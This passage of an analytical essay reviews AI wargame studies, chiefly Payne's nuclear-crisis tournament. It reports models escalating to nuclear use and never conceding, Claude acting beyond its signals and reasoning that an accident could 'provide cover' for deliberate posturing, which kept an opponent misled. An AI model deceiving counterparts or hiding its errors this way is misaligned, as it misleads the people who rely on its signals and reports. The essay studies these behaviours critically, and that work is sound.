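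The models also predicted different opponents. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts come from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Its average error against the other two models was probably higher than 97. Payne doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, so it is unclear how much the models' long assessments improved the forecasts.

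### Threats, concessions and copies

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. The paper gives the de-escalation rate after actual nuclear use as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), about the same rate as for nuclear-level actions overall.

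Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because he gives no rate of de-escalation after conventional actions for comparison. A count of responses also can't include the moves that deterrence prevented.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a model that understood them little reason to concede, whatever its training. A side lost territory by conceding, and gained almost nothing it couldn't have gained by returning to the starting positions. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing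 down would set off a cascade of defections or new challenges.

The rules also left out much of what makes nuclear deterrence mutual. Mutual destruction counted only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war simultaneously. A side that launched alone could gain enough territory to win before the other side had another turn.

Games between copies of the same model differed widely. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. One copy, almost 4 points behind, threatened the other's cities while the other made a lesser nuclear threat, and this swung the balance by nearly 9 points. Two copies of Gemini went nuclear on turn 1 and finished on turn 9. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while one slowly lost ground.

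Payne treats the Claude game as a "credibility trap", in which each side believed the other's threats and escalated faster as a result. But the copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they did the opposite. Credibility itself seems to matter less than what each side is credibly expected to do. This comparison is loose, because each pair of copies played only one game, and each played a different scenario.

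### Why opponents missed GPT-5.2's change

GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in games without a deadline to 200 in games with one, and its opponents repeatedly failed to predict this. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, but that desperation might override whatever was holding it back. Claude still forecast only a demonstration explosion (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened cities (850) and won.

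Gemini underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate in two games. In one, it wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, then forecast a nuclear threat (350), but GPT-5.2 chose the final warning before a strategic attack (950). In the other, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes (725).

Payne argues that the models recognized the danger but could not integrate it into their forecasts. The form of the question may explain part of this, since each model had to name a single action. If Gemini put the chance of a strike at 30% and the chance of a lesser threat at 50%, it was right to name the threat, and the test would be whether it guarded against the strike. In the standoff game, holding is the better choice if there is just over a 10% chance that the opponent will press. A forecast of the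 most likely action can therefore omit the probability that should determine the choice, and Payne asked only whether confidence was high, medium or low.

The opponents also seem to have put too much weight on past behavior. On turn 18 of the second Gemini game, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional assault. Gemini interpreted this as part of a pattern of bluffing and predicted that the pattern would continue. The zero-order agents in the Groningen simulations made predictions in much the same way. A first-order agent would have worked out what it would do itself if it were losing with almost no time left, and both sides knew the deadline.

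On the next turn, GPT-5.2 accurately signaled the nuclear campaign it had chosen. But according to Payne's most detailed description of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so the signal couldn't deter the opponent on that turn, though it could affect GPT-5.2's later reputation.

GPT-5.2 made a different error in modeling Claude. Claude often acted more forcefully than it had signaled, which GPT-5.2 attributed to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 mostly acted as it had signaled and didn't consider that Claude might be exceeding its signals on purpose. He notes that Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but exceeded them in 70% of actions scored between 200 and 500.

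That pattern is consistent with deliberate deception but doesn't prove it. An unusually forceful action is likely to exceed its signal whatever the cause, so sorting turns by the force of the action exaggerates the effect. Across all turns, Claude went well above its signal 18% of the time and well below it 11% of the time. GPT-5.2's diagnosis of poor calibration was therefore more reasonable than it sounds, though it should also have treated deception as a possibility.

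### Accidents that only one side knows about

Accidents, rather than deception or poor judgment, caused some of the gaps between signals and actions. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened on 46 turns and affected 18 of the 21 games.

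Accidents also caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Some of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but the main text is clear that it didn't. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately, on turn 4 of a scenario that warned of "total annihilation" for the side that hesitated. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only increase escalation and that the paper's totals count them among the models' actions. Both objections seem fair, and they matter most for GPT-5.2, which stopped short of all-out war every time it had the choice.

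An accident can damage each side's beliefs about the other more than it damages their forces. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) explains how. It defines *mistrust* as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, *misperception* as an imperfect view of its actions, and *misunderstanding* as uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how much it trusts you.

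In their model, two sides meet repeatedly and take turns to move first. Some players are aggressors who always make hostile moves, while the rest want peace if the other side does. A peaceful move occasionally looks hostile to the side that moves second. Players consider only the current encounter, but they remember what they saw in earlier ones.

The payoffs of the surprise-attack game fit this model. Suppose each side starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the other is an aggressor, and 1% of peaceful moves look hostile. A peaceful player that moves first will offer peace as long as its suspicion is below 49.5%.

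Now suppose B misreads A's peaceful first move as hostile. B's suspicion jumps from 5% to 84%, because aggressors always make hostile moves and peaceful players seldom appear to. B is therefore hostile when its turn comes to move first. If A knows about the misreading, A can excuse B's hostility and keep offering peace until B sees an offer correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful players eventually settle into peace when both know about every misperception.

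If A doesn't know why B is hostile, it has three possible explanations: B is an aggressor, B misread A, or A misread B. A puts the chance that B is an aggressor at 73%, so it turns hostile too. B sees the hostility it expected, and neither side offers peace again. The original misperception lasted for one encounter, but A never learns that B thinks A moved first with hostile intent.

Payne's accidents fall between these two cases, because the side that had the accident knew about it. Admitting it could have brought the game closer to the version in which trust recovers. The simulation prompted the models to consider admitting their accidents, but none ever did. Claude instead reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, since the opponent would see both as part of one strategy. This belief about the opponent's belief was probably correct, but Claude used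 it to prolong the misunderstanding. An admission might not have helped anyway, because a side that had escalated on purpose could also claim an accident.

The opponents read accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances. The simulation encouraged this mistake by making accidents look the same as betrayals. Its record of earlier turns labeled large gaps as escalation "beyond signal" and kept serious nuclear cases on display for ten turns or more.

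Forgetting can sometimes restore peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider players who remember only the last move they saw. As time passes, these players know that there have been more chances for an error, so they treat hostility as weaker evidence of the other side's character. With the numbers above, they try peace again every six encounters. If errors are ten times rarer, they try only every 55 encounters, because a hostile move is then stronger evidence of bad intent. Better sensors would make these conflicts rarer but also longer, and the share of time spent in conflict would not fall to zero.

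### Does the model escalate, or the game?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a mostly peaceful simulation by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with an old border dispute and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave one side, Red, additional tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again found ways to avoid war, this time without demonstrations. The analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

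League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their setup also differed from Payne's in two ways, because his models chose from a menu and had goals built into the scenario. They say they don't know which difference mattered. Their third version changed the goal, so the goal is the more likely cause of the change they saw. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the goal and the menu separately.

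In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training texts instead. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts rarely reach the public record. The two explanations could both be right, since a model might have learned many ways to win by making threats and few ways to accept a loss, but make threats only when it is instructed to win.

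Other simulations have ended less decisively. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes model runs in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. In Payne's tournament, a stalemate between the forces could still count as a victory, because a side could win on territory when time ran out.

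Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent. They gave the models 76 escalation scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Payne's 95% is a share of games rather than choices, so it conflicts less with the low rate of use than it seems to. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the deadlines, the models or an opponent that was also escalating.

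The benchmark also suggests a limit on how well anyone could predict these models. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. The experimenters used a setting that makes answers vary, so a military system might answer more consistently. But an opponent can't reliably predict a choice that would change on a second try, however many layers of belief the opponent considers.

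Seemingly minor details of the prompt also changed the answers. Averaged across the eight models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect countries' real strategies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

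The language of the prompt had an even larger effect on one model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the last move of a crisis against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of 30 English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, and most of those launched nearly every time in any language.

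In a further test of the winning position, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The original rate was 40%, so the instruction to reason in English more than doubled it, despite containing nothing about strategy. These results don't measure deterrence, because the opponent couldn't retaliate, but they do mean that a rival who had studied a model in one language might badly mispredict it in another.

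Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames, which exist to study human judgment. They argue that such games provide data about language models but very little about a crisis run by people. League and Dawson reply that machine decisions deserve study in their own right, because officials will increasingly consult models. But they too consider claims about particular biases unfounded on the present evidence. They add that repetition alone won't fix that, because repeating a measurement doesn't remove a systematic error.

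### Reading beliefs from a role

In Payne's tournament, the evidence that GPT-5.2's behavior changed under deadlines is stronger than the evidence that its success did. Against other models, it used nuclear weapons in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, compared with about 6% for the split in its six wins across the twelve games. The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear choices by only 4 percentage points, which is some evidence that alarming language alone doesn't explain the change.

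It is harder to judge whether the models worked out each other's character. Payne quotes GPT-5.2's view that Gemini's leader was given to "dramatic gestures" and had a "dangerously high risk tolerance". Almost the same words appear in the intelligence briefing that the simulation gave to any model facing that leader, so GPT-5.2 may have been repeating its briefing rather than inferring anything about its opponent. Gemini's remarks about its own useful unpredictability likewise echo the biography of the leader it was playing. The models did behave differently from one another in the same roles, however, so the briefings can't explain all of their behavior.

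Requiring a forecast may also have changed the behavior it was meant to reveal. In the inspection game of Sohail and colleagues, asking models to predict the employer's move first raised the scores of all three models tested. A system that isn't asked for a forecast might therefore act differently in a crisis.

The design does allow a direct test of whether forecasts guide decisions, because each model's forecast passes word for word into the step where it chooses an action. An experimenter could replace a forecast of restraint with a forecast of attack and leave everything else unchanged. If the action stayed the same, the model's stated beliefs about its opponent would have had little effect on its choice. If the model backed down instead, it would be treating the crisis like the standoff game, and if it struck first, like the surprise-attack game.
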